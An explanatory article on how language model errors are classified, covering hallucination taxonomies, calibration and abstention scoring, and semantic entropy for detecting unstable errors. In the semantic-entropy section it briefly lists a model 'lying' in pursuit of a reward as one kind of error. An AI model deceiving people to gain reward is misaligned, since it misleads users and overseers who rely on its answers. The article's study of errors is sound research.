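# How to classify language model errors: hallucination taxonomies and whether errors are systematic

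## What counts as an error and what it would mean for errors to be orderly

A large language model writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Much of what they write is true, but some is false, and the false parts usually read as smoothly as the true ones. False output is commonly called "hallucination", though definitions of the word differ. Some people think these errors are random noise, while others think they recur, follow rules and agree with the model's other output. Choosing between these views requires some knowledge of how a model arrives at an answer and what makes an answer wrong. It also requires deciding what "random" means, because the word covers several different claims.

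### From prompt to answer

The text a user types is the prompt. The program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them through a neural network, a very large calculation whose adjustable numbers (the weights) are set during training. The network returns a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with only four candidate words. After "So long and thanks for", "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If it picked "all", "the" now has probability 0.77. It repeats this until it picks a special end marker. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed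 from all the text before that token. A prompt therefore fixes a probability for every possible continuation.

Chance enters at the picking step. A program can always take the most probable token, a method known as greedy decoding. More often it samples: it draws a random number and picks each token as often as its probability prescribes, so that "the" would come after "thanks for" about one time in three. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. If u_i is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

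p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

At τ = 1 this gives the four numbers above. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering τ to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering τ to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely. "Temperature zero" is shorthand for greedy decoding.

The random numbers come from a generator that starts at a chosen value, the seed, and the same seed yields the same draws. Even so, replies to the same prompt often vary with a fixed seed or a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. Servers process many users' prompts in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) −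 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. Testers also can't always choose the temperature. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) sampled one model, Sonnet 5, at its provider's default temperature because the service refused any other setting.

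Sampling, however, does not change the probabilities it draws from. With fixed weights and a fixed prompt, they stay the same apart from rounding differences, and a wrong answer can have a probability of 2 percent or 98 percent. A model that samples every token at random may therefore give the same wrong answer almost every time, so random sampling is not evidence that the errors are random.

The probabilities come from training, which has two phases. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each next token in billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The network picks up facts this way because true sentences are common. For example, "The square root of 4 is" nearly always precedes "2". But the network is trained to match the text whether or not the text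 is true. The resulting base model continues documents and is poor at following requests. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", an early GPT model produced "The small dog crossed the road."

Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant. They train it on requests paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses where people or other models preferred one, and then on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Only the last stage tests directly for correctness. For example, Jurafsky and Martin reprint a preference pair about whether ketchup is a smoothie in which the preferred reply is false.

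### Confidence and declining to answer

A model attaches probabilities to its answers, and calibration is the match between those probabilities and how often the answers are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this by analogy with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast of rain. Calibration is different from accuracy. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Among the models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

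"Confidence" here can mean either the probability that the network assigns to an answer or a phrase in the reply, such as "I am 90 percent sure". The phrase is also generated text and may not match the probability. *Position* (2026), an argument for training models to be consistent with themselves, treats the stated figure as a model's description of how often it would answer the question correctly over many attempts. The paper also notes that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used in much of post-training.

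A model can also abstain. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and finds that it ranges from a flat "I don't know" to replies that disclaim knowledge but still offer a suggestion. *AbstentionBench* (2025) does not count a direct answer without adequate caveats as abstention. Abstaining makes it trivially easy to avoid falsehood. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a question-and-answer database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else.

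A model that avoided errors by abstaining whenever it was unsure would be nearly useless, so it needs a rule for when to risk an answer. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule with an explicit threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering beats abstaining only when the model is more than 90 percent confident. The rule works only as well as the model is calibrated, since an overconfident model will answer when it should abstain.

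The remaining case is a hedged wrong answer, such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1921". A strict marker scores it as wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) separates it from hallucination because the hedge, unlike a confident falsehood, warns the reader to check.

### Wrong by which standard

Markers can disagree about confident answers too. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summaries would mark this wrong because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general knowledge would mark it right.

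The reply is a faithfulness error, meaning that it departs from the text or instruction the model was given, rather than a factuality error, which departs from how the world is. A summary can also be faithful but factually wrong, as when it accurately repeats a wrong date from a newspaper article. And a reply can lack support from its source without contradicting it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna that was supposed to rely on the company's documents but answered from general memory instead. The answer was correct, but the documents did not support it.

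An answer can also be an error because it breaks an instruction. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday, told it to give the day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were factually wrong, since the true date is in autumn. If the model didn't know the date, each answer also broke the instruction to answer only if it knew. The reply "some time in autumn" would have been true but would still have broken the format instruction.

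Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone who marks an answer wrong has already decided what counts as true, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. In the Holmes case, the last choice alone determines whether the answer is an error. These choices affect any count of errors. A model that always ranks its memory above the document it is given will look unreliable at summarising and reliable on general knowledge, even though it does the same thing in both.

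### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Given a standard for what counts as an error, errors can be arbitrary or orderly in three senses. An error is stable if it stays the same when someone repeats or rewords the question, and unstable if it changes. It is patterned if a rule can predict when it occurs or what the wrong answer will be. It is integrated if the model also draws on the false answer in other tasks and that answer fits with its answers to related questions.

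An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Three models are each asked ten times what year the English village of Harrow Fen opened its first public library. The correct answer is 1934.

| Model | Ten sampled answers | Same question about other villages | Related questions, each in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1907, 1904, 1911, 1906, 1909, 1905, 1912, 1908, 1903, 1910 | Always a year from 1903 to 1912, whatever the truth | No agreement from one reply to the next |
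| B | 1921, ten times | Some right, some wrong, no visible tendency | Dates the fiftieth anniversary to 2008; denies that the village had a library in 1930 |
| C | 1921, ten times | Some right, some wrong, no visible tendency | Dates the centenary to 2021; lists the library among the village's buildings in 1930 |

Model A's errors are unstable but patterned. It never gives the same year twice, but anyone who knows the rule can predict the decade it will give for an untested village. A tester who looked only at the ten answers might call them random. The rule might come from the training text, since Andrew Carnegie paid for many British libraries in those years. Model B gives the same answer every time, but that answer fits no wider pattern. Model C's ten answers are identical to B's, and the two models differ only in the last column.

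Each property is easy to misjudge. Stability depends on temperature. A wrong answer that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives, like "all" over "the" in the textbook example, will come up almost every time at τ = 0.1. Ten identical answers also don't prove that the model would never give another, since a wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 comes up ten times out of ten about one time in three. Rewording a prompt is a different test from repeating it, because rewording changes the probabilities, while repeating only samples from them again.

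Somebody can find a formula that fits any ten numbers after seeing them, so a rule about a model's errors has to hold for new questions too. The rule may also predict when the model will be wrong but not which wrong answer it will give. For example, a village's obscurity could be an excellent predictor of whether the model will get the date of its library wrong, without predicting which year it will give.

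Tests of integration need new conversations, as in the table, because a model predicts from text that includes its own earlier replies. Once Model A has written "1907", it will very likely answer a follow-up about the centenary with "2007", so even Model A appears to have a settled view within a single chat.

Research papers sometimes conflate these properties. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of models on mortgage applications, allows for two kinds of failure, random guessing and "consistent false belief". Its evidence for belief is that a model is several times more likely to err on a second version of a case if it erred on the first than if it got the first right. But a mixture of easy and hard questions can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model always gets fifty questions right and guesses blindly among four options on fifty more, so that all its errors come from guessing. Its chance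 of a wrong second answer is 75 percent after a wrong first answer and 15 percent after a right one, because most right answers come from the easy half. The ratio is 5, which is within the range of 3.0 to 10.7 that *MortarBench* reports.

### What depends on the answer

Whether errors are systematic matters most immediately for fixing them. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) says that systematic errors share a cause, so one fix removes many of them, while random errors have no common cause, and patching them one by one does damage elsewhere. It places hallucinations in neither class, reasoning that the model generates them independently of the source text. That seems too hasty, since Model A's errors may well have a common cause whether or not a source text is present.

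A simple remedy is to ask several times and keep the most frequent answer. This helps when the right answer is the most likely one but sampling sometimes misses it. It doesn't help with Model A, which never produces 1934, or with B and C, which give the same wrong answer every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) documents confident errors that recur across runs and prompts. According to Kim and colleagues, if some equivalent wording brings out the right answer, changing the prompt or sampling settings may be enough, and if none does, the model probably needs outside information or further training. Patching an integrated error can also replace a consistent mistake with a contradiction, as when a patch corrects C's year but leaves its centenary at 2021.

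How far a user can trust a model also depends on whether its errors are orderly. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) observes that people tend to make mistakes in clusters, at the edges of what they know, and often while admitting ignorance. Institutions have built their checks around those habits. The paper holds that language models' errors lack this clustering. If so, a user has to check everything with equal care. But a reader who knows Model A's rule can ignore its library dates and has no reason to doubt the rest because of them. Errors this predictable are much easier to catch, even though they are just as frequent.

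Errors are also evidence about the system that makes them. Model A's answers suggest that it has learned roughly when English villages got libraries but nothing about this village in particular. Model B seems to have associated a string of digits with a particular wording. Model C uses the wrong year as it would use the right one, both in calculating anniversaries and in listing buildings. If any of the three has a false belief about Harrow Fen, it is Model C.

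## Hallucination taxonomies: sorting errors by what they contradict

Most researchers who sort language model errors start from what the output conflicts with, such as a source document, an instruction or known facts. Their categories date from when "hallucination" had a much narrower meaning.

### From unfaithful summaries to any falsehood

*Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) traces the word "hallucination" to machine translation researchers, who used it for output that was fluent in the target language but disconnected from the original sentence. They took the word from psychiatry, where it means a perception-like experience without an external stimulus.

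Researchers in summarisation made the term more precise. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts as hallucination anything in a summary that a reader could not infer from the source document, even if it is true. For example, one human-written reference summary includes the year 2016, which is not in the article, so by this definition the human writer hallucinated it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) broadens the definition to include text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

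These definitions need a source text, and many questions to a chatbot come without one. Later surveys let world knowledge stand in for the source, so that any false statement could count. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, goes further still, with a definition from computability theory. Let f(s) be the one correct output for an input s, and let h_i(s) be the model's output after i stages of training. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, for every i, there is some s for which

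h_i(s) ≠ f(s)

If hallucination means any difference between a model's output and a ground-truth function f, an arithmetic error counts, and so does answering "I don't know" to a question that has an answer. Hallucination is inevitable under this definition. The proof lists every state of every model and constructs an f that differs from each of them on at least one input. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' point that a program could avoid hallucinating by abstaining, because they don't count abstention as hallucination.

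The older meaning is still in use. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 evaluations from 2019 to 2024 in which people marked output for hallucination. Faithfulness to the source was by far the most common standard, partly because 31 of the evaluations concerned summaries, which have a source to check. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, and for eleven the surveyors couldn't tell what the standard was. Five papers gave no definition, and one told its annotators to give a 0 for "no stuff that is not factual".

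Schmidtová and colleagues find that definitions of hallucination differ in three ways: what the annotator compares the output with, whether a claim must contradict that standard or merely lack support from it, and how finely the scheme divides errors. Kim and colleagues, who audited what hallucination papers measure, say that clarifying this is a community effort.

### The main divisions

The oldest division is between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. In the 2020 summarisation paper, an intrinsic hallucination uses material from the document but misrepresents it. One example is "former London mayor", which the summariser built from terms in the article but which the article does not support. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document doesn't contain, such as the name "Nigel" in one summary.

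Later surveys make the same division by whether the output contradicts the source. Brunello gives the example of a source that says apples can be green, yellow or red. "Apples can only be blue" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source. "All apples are delicious" is extrinsic because the source neither states it nor rules it out.

A second scheme divides hallucinations into factuality errors and faithfulness errors. Each has subtypes, shown here with Brunello's examples.

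| Type | Subtype | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factual contradiction | The output conflicts with a known fact | Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon |
| Factuality | Factual fabrication | No evidence supports or refutes the output | Unicorns roamed the plains of Atlantis around 10,000 BC |
| Faithfulness | Instruction inconsistency | The output does not do what the prompt requested | The model answers a question that it should have translated into Spanish |
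| Faithfulness | Context inconsistency | The output conflicts with the supplied text | The text gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres (1,083 ft), and the model replies "1,083 metres" |
| Faithfulness | Logical inconsistency | The steps of the reasoning conflict with one another | The model works out that Nick has 3 apples left, then adds 2 apples to 6 and gets 8 |

The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Many people would say the unicorn claim contradicts what is known about unicorns, which would make it a contradiction rather than a fabrication. The last example also gives the wrong answer, since Nick has 5 apples.

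Surveys still use this scheme, with variations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) has the same five subtypes, but its context inconsistency subtype also covers replies based on the model's memory instead of the supplied text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists conflict with the model's own earlier output as a kind of faithfulness error. *HAD* (2025) has eleven fine-grained categories and separates replies that perform the wrong kind of task from those that perform the right task in the wrong format, length or tone.

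Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, divide hallucinations into three types:

- An input-conflicting hallucination deviates from what the user supplied. A user asks for a summary of a paragraph about a friend called Hill, and the model calls him Lucas.
- A context-conflicting hallucination conflicts with the model's own earlier output. A model describes Adam Silver as the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, and a few sentences later calls the commissioner Stern.
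- A fact-conflicting hallucination conflicts with world knowledge or can't be verified by it. A model names Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, who was in fact the son of Dulce of Barcelona.

Zhang and colleagues use "context" to mean what the model has already written, while in the factuality and faithfulness scheme it means the text that the user or a search system supplied. One paper would therefore count only the Eiffel Tower mistake as a context error, and the other only the Silver mistake.

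Zhang and colleagues also count all uncheckable claims as fact-conflicting, because they want a standard that annotators can apply. Some researchers would exempt certain claims of this kind, such as a plausible idea for a research paper. Zhang and colleagues concede that the question is complex and that some hallucinations do no harm.

### How "extrinsic" changed its meaning

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to measuring hallucination by whether statements are true, which they treat as a separate matter called factuality. They keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefine the second. An intrinsic hallucination is still output that is inconsistent with the input. An extrinsic hallucination is now output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the input can neither support nor refute.

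On this view, a false answer is not necessarily a hallucination. If a model's training text ends before the 2024 Paris Olympics and the model names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Games, its answer is out of date but agrees with its training text. The same goes for errors on TruthfulQA, a widely used test with questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Bang and colleagues class it as a test of factuality because its wrong answers come from falsehoods that people wrote and models learned.

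The separation is useful in practice because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less without knowing any more, while a model with access to a search engine gains facts. Their results for models from 2024 support this. On 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, GPT-4o refused 4 percent and got 45 percent of the rest wrong. Llama-3.1-405B refused 57 percent and got 27 percent of the rest wrong. Llama hallucinated less often when it answered, but GPT-4o gave more correct answers overall, 53 percent against 32 percent.

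The distinction also bears on whether errors are systematic. Someone with access to the training text could predict a copied falsehood by reading it there, but could not use this method to predict one the model put together itself.

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. They mark an answer as hallucinated if it disagrees with the reference answer from Wikipedia, but a test of factuality could make the same comparison. If a model gives a wrong date that it picked up from another website, the test counts it as a hallucination, although Bang and colleagues say that a false answer consistent with the training data should not count as one. Another of their tests comes closer to their definition. It asks about things that do not exist, such as an invented animal species, so no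 training text can support a description of them. GPT-4o failed to reject the false premise in 42 percent of cases, and Llama-3.1-405B in 7 percent.

Cossio's taxonomy, published in the same year, defines extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with "training data or reality". The Tokyo answer has no clear label under this definition because it agrees with the training data but not with reality.

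### One wrong output under four schemes

An invented example shows how far the schemes diverge. Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a newspaper cutting about the library in the village of Harrow Fen. The cutting reports that the library opened in 1934 and doesn't mention who paid for it. The model writes that the library opened in 1934 with money from Andrew Carnegie. The parish council actually paid, but a local-history website in the model's training data wrongly credits Carnegie.

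| Scheme | Label for the Carnegie claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original intrinsic and extrinsic | Extrinsic | The cutting contains nothing about Carnegie |
| Factuality and faithfulness | Factual contradiction | The council paid |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input-conflicting and fact-conflicting | The cutting contains nothing about Carnegie, and the council paid |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | The input does not support the claim, but the training data does |

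The first and last schemes both use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but they classify the Carnegie claim in opposite ways. Bang and colleagues define intrinsic hallucinations broadly enough to include claims that the input doesn't support, which the original definition called extrinsic. Their label also depends on the training data, which readers of the summary can't see. If the website weren't in the training data, the Carnegie claim would also fit their definition of an extrinsic hallucination, even if the summary stayed the same.

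Zhang and colleagues give the claim two labels because they count a hallucination as input-conflicting if it adds a detail missing from the source. In one of their examples, a model read several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and then named a Japanese temple that the paragraphs never mentioned. Surveys differ on whether the Carnegie claim is also a faithfulness error under the second scheme. Brunello describes context inconsistency as direct contradiction, which the claim is not, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* would include the claim if the model had disregarded the cutting.

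Anyone comparing two published rates of "extrinsic hallucination" should therefore check how each paper defines the term. One paper may have counted unsupported additions to summaries, while the other counted wrong answers to trivia questions.

### A true fact that the source leaves out

Now suppose that the model had written that the parish council paid. This is true, but it still isn't in the cutting.

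In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found that much of the content that summarisers add without support from the source is true and can give readers useful background. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* also says that such additions could improve summaries, and that few researchers had tried to evaluate them.

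The council claim is still an extrinsic hallucination under the original definition. Zhang and colleagues would have to call it input-conflicting, as they did with the temple. Bang and colleagues explicitly say that hallucinated content can be factual. The factuality and faithfulness scheme, at least as Brunello describes it, has no subtype for the council claim, because the claim contradicts neither real-world facts nor the cutting.

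Picking one scheme seems wrong, because the answer depends on what the summary is for. Someone curious about the library benefits from knowing who paid for it. An archivist who wants a record of what the cutting contains is misled, and can't tell which parts of the summary came from it. The problem is that one label covers two questions, whether the source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. Answering them separately shows that the council and Carnegie claims are both unsupported, but only the council claim is true.

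Cao and colleagues built a detector that classifies names and other entities unsupported by the source as factual or not. It uses two probabilities for each entity, both from masked language models, which estimate how likely a word is to fill a blank. A general pretrained model supplies the first (the prior), and a model with further training for the task supplies the second (the posterior). The detector's classifications correlated strongly with human judgments. They then used the detector as a reward in training a summariser. A reward that penalised every unsupported addition would also have discouraged the true ones. With the detector as the reward, the summaries became more factual without copying more from the source.

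### What happens when people apply the labels

A classification scheme can seem clear and still be hard to apply. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), experts checked 4,000 answers written by one fairly small model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, to Arabic questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. They marked the exact words that were wrong, not just the whole answer, so an answer with two mistakes could receive two labels. They found errors in 1,789 answers (44.7 percent) and marked 2,419 wrong passages.

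Factual contradictions made up 58.9 percent of the passages, context inconsistencies 27.4 percent and fabrications 11.1 percent. Nonsensical or irrelevant replies accounted for 1.5 percent and logical inconsistencies for 1.1 percent. The last figure covers only conflicts within a single reply, so it is not evidence that the model's false answers are consistent with one another.

The mix of error types varied widely by subject. In science, 92.6 percent of the wrong passages were factual contradictions, while in Islamic knowledge 60.9 percent were context inconsistencies. Geography had the most fabrication, at 28.7 percent. Some of this variation may reflect a pattern in the model's errors. Questions about Islam, for example, often ask for a verse or a saying, which gives the model more chances to get a source wrong. But a different expert marked each subject, so some of the variation could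 also come from differences between the experts.

Bekhouche and colleagues give "context inconsistency" a third meaning. The model received no documents, and the label covers claims that the experts' evidence doesn't support, along with wrong citations and attributions. The examples suggest that the experts had room to differ over labels. Asked which chapter of the Quran has two places for prostration, the model named the right chapter but gave verses 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77. Bekhouche and colleagues label this a numeric error, under factual contradiction, though their definition of a citation mismatch includes linking a claim to the wrong verse. In another answer, the model credited Moses instead of Noah with building ships and cited the wrong verses. They label this a context inconsistency, as a wrong attribution of a source, although naming the wrong person fits their definition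 of an entity error.

Reviewers and experts still agreed closely. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92 on whether an answer contained an error, 0.86 on its broad type and 0.80 on its narrow type. However, the reviewers were checking records that the experts had already labelled, which makes agreement easier to reach than labelling from scratch. Schmidtová and colleagues found that 27 of their 64 evaluations reported no agreement figure. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators often failed to distinguish between correctness, relevance, consistency and support from sources, even when given separate criteria.

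Labels can also change what people notice. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied a system that answers questions about scientific papers by retrieving passages and passing them to Mixtral, an open model. They used 68 questions and answers to build a list of 20 kinds of error in seven categories. Ten other scientists then asked the system about papers they had written. Each scientist first criticised the answers freely, then reviewed them again using a checklist based on the 20 kinds of error.

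The checklist helped scientists most with invented citation details. One scientist had noticed these unaided, after spotting mistakes in their own name, and eight found them with the checklist. The number of scientists reporting invented page, table and figure numbers rose only from one to two, and no more scientists reported invented terms or numerical data. Scientists probably do not check a reference list until somebody asks them to. Since the checklist always came second, a second reading might account for some of the gain, but a second reading alone would probably have turned up more errors of every kind.

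The same study also found problems that a scheme based on contradiction leaves out. Without the checklist, eight of the ten scientists complained that an answer missed the main point of a paper, and eight that the system had misunderstood the question. When one asked how a certain optical device is made, the system described the device's properties and uses. The scientist found most of the reply true, but none of it answered the question. An omission doesn't contradict anything, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly class incomplete answers as a separate problem from hallucination. Counting only contradictions could therefore produce a low error rate for a system that its users find close to useless.

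### Symptoms and causes

The main objection to all these schemes is that they sort errors by symptom, so two errors with the same label may have nothing else in common. For example, all three models that misdated the Harrow Fen library made factual contradictions, which Zhang and colleagues would call fact-conflicting. But only Model A's answers kept changing, and only Model C's were consistent with its other answers. Neither label captures these differences, which matter for deciding whether errors are systematic.

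One cause can also produce several types of error. A model that favors outdated information from its training over the document it is given produces both context inconsistencies and factual contradictions.

Brunello describes an alternative by Wang and colleagues that sorts errors by the component at fault. The model may lack knowledge or have outdated knowledge, the retrieved text may distract it, or an early wrong word may cause errors in the rest of the sentence. Cossio also lists causes separately from symptoms, but adversarial attacks, in which someone designs a prompt to make the model fail, appear in both lists. Cossio sorts the symptoms by several principles at once, including the kind of conflict, the subject matter, the harm and the task. If a chatbot invents a court case against a living person, that single error counts as a fabrication, a legal inaccuracy and defamation.

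An argument for sorting errors by symptom is that people can check symptoms without knowing the cause. An annotator needs only the summary and the cutting to mark the Carnegie claim as unsupported. Finding out why the model wrote it would require access to the training data or the network, and even that might not be enough. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose an open system partly because, with a closed commercial one, they could not have told a failed search from a faulty memory or bad reasoning. They also left system failures off the scientists' checklist because recognising them requires knowing how language models work. *HalluLens* loses some of the advantage of sorting by symptom because it defines extrinsic hallucination by reference to training data that most annotators can't see.

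The reply is convincing for correcting a text. An editor who finds an invented quotation must remove it whatever produced it, and counting invented quotations helps in choosing between two systems. But the reply is much weaker when someone wants to predict or prevent the next error, because none of these schemes records even whether the model gives the same wrong answer when asked again.

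## Errors that change on repetition and errors that stay the same

Asking a model the same question again is a simple way to learn more about an error. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this test to define and detect "confabulations", which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. By arbitrary, they mean that the answer depends on details that should make no difference, such as the random seed. They borrowed the term from psychiatry, where it refers to false accounts that people give without meaning to deceive.

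The paper's example is a question about what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. A model confabulates if it answers the same prompt sometimes with "G12C" and sometimes with "G12D", a different mutation at the same position.

Farquhar and colleagues separate confabulation from three other kinds of error that can look the same to a reader:

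- The model is consistently wrong because it learned from bad data, such as text that repeats a common misconception.
- The model "lies" in pursuit of a reward.
- The model reasons or generalises badly in a systematic way.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of school-level maths problems, gives clear examples of bad reasoning that recurs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small maths model, repeatedly made the same unjustified unit conversion when a problem mentioned one cup of water, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Changing the random seed did not help, but changing a number in the problem could.

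The division mixes two questions, whether an error is stable and what caused it, and stability doesn't always indicate the cause. If a misconception and the truth are both common in the training text, a model may give each about half the time. That error comes from bad data, but it also depends on the seed. Model B dated the Harrow Fen library to 1921 ten times out of ten, and that answer may have no basis in the training text. It still isn't arbitrary in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, because it was the same every time. It is safest to read their "confabulation" as a name for an unstable error and to treat any claim about its cause as a further hypothesis.

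### How semantic entropy works

Measuring instability requires a way to tell whether two answers differ. Farquhar and colleagues compare meanings instead of wording, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Their method has three steps.

1. **Sampling.** The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1. It also answers once at temperature 0.1, and this answer, which stands for the model's best attempt, is the one they mark right or wrong.
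2. **Clustering.** Another language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question. If so, they go into the same cluster.
3. **Computing the entropy.** The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. If P(c) is the resulting probability of cluster c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

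Some companies don't reveal the probabilities of their models' answers. For these models, a discrete version uses the share of sampled answers in cluster c as P(c).

Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question ten times, giving "G12C" six times and "G12D" four times. The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). It would be ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if they were identical.

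The score measures how much the answers vary, regardless of which one is right. Six "G12D" and four "G12C" answers would also give 0.67 nats, even though the most frequent answer would then be wrong. Ten "G12D" answers would score 0, as would ten correct ones. The method therefore cannot detect stable errors, and Farquhar and colleagues say that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

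Mistakes in clustering can also distort the score. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The program put these in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the method, describes the opposite mistake in a blog post with the same title as the paper. When asked what encephalitis inflames, a model gave both "brain" and "central nervous system", and the program treated them as equivalent. OATML estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering the question once.

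A long answer needs extra steps because it makes many claims, and a second attempt may cover different ones. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. They then had GPT-4 answer each question three more times and measured how much those answers and the original claim disagreed.

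### What semantic entropy caught and what it missed

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all small or old by current standards, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

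Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from exact wording, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the network's internal activity. Farquhar and colleagues note that the classifier could in principle detect stable errors as well, and they take its lower score as a sign that confabulations are a principal category of error. This inference is weak because the classifier had only 400 training examples per set of questions and may have been poor at detecting errors of every kind.

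In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that semantic entropy can't detect. They call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They compared detectors on these errors and on errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent ones, which is about chance or worse.

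That result is nearly true by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors that had no spread. The other detectors also did worse, which is more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the score of a classifier that uses the model's internal activity fell from 0.91 to 0.73 when it was tested on a kind of question it had not trained on. Adding a classifier that uses a second model's activity as it processes the same answer raised the score to 0.83. This probably helps because models seldom share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

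Tan and colleagues also compared models with 1 to 72 billion weights. Varying errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. On these short factual questions, self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors. The exact share depends on the sampling temperature. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, and some of the errors they count as self-consistent might vary at 1, the temperature Farquhar and colleagues used.

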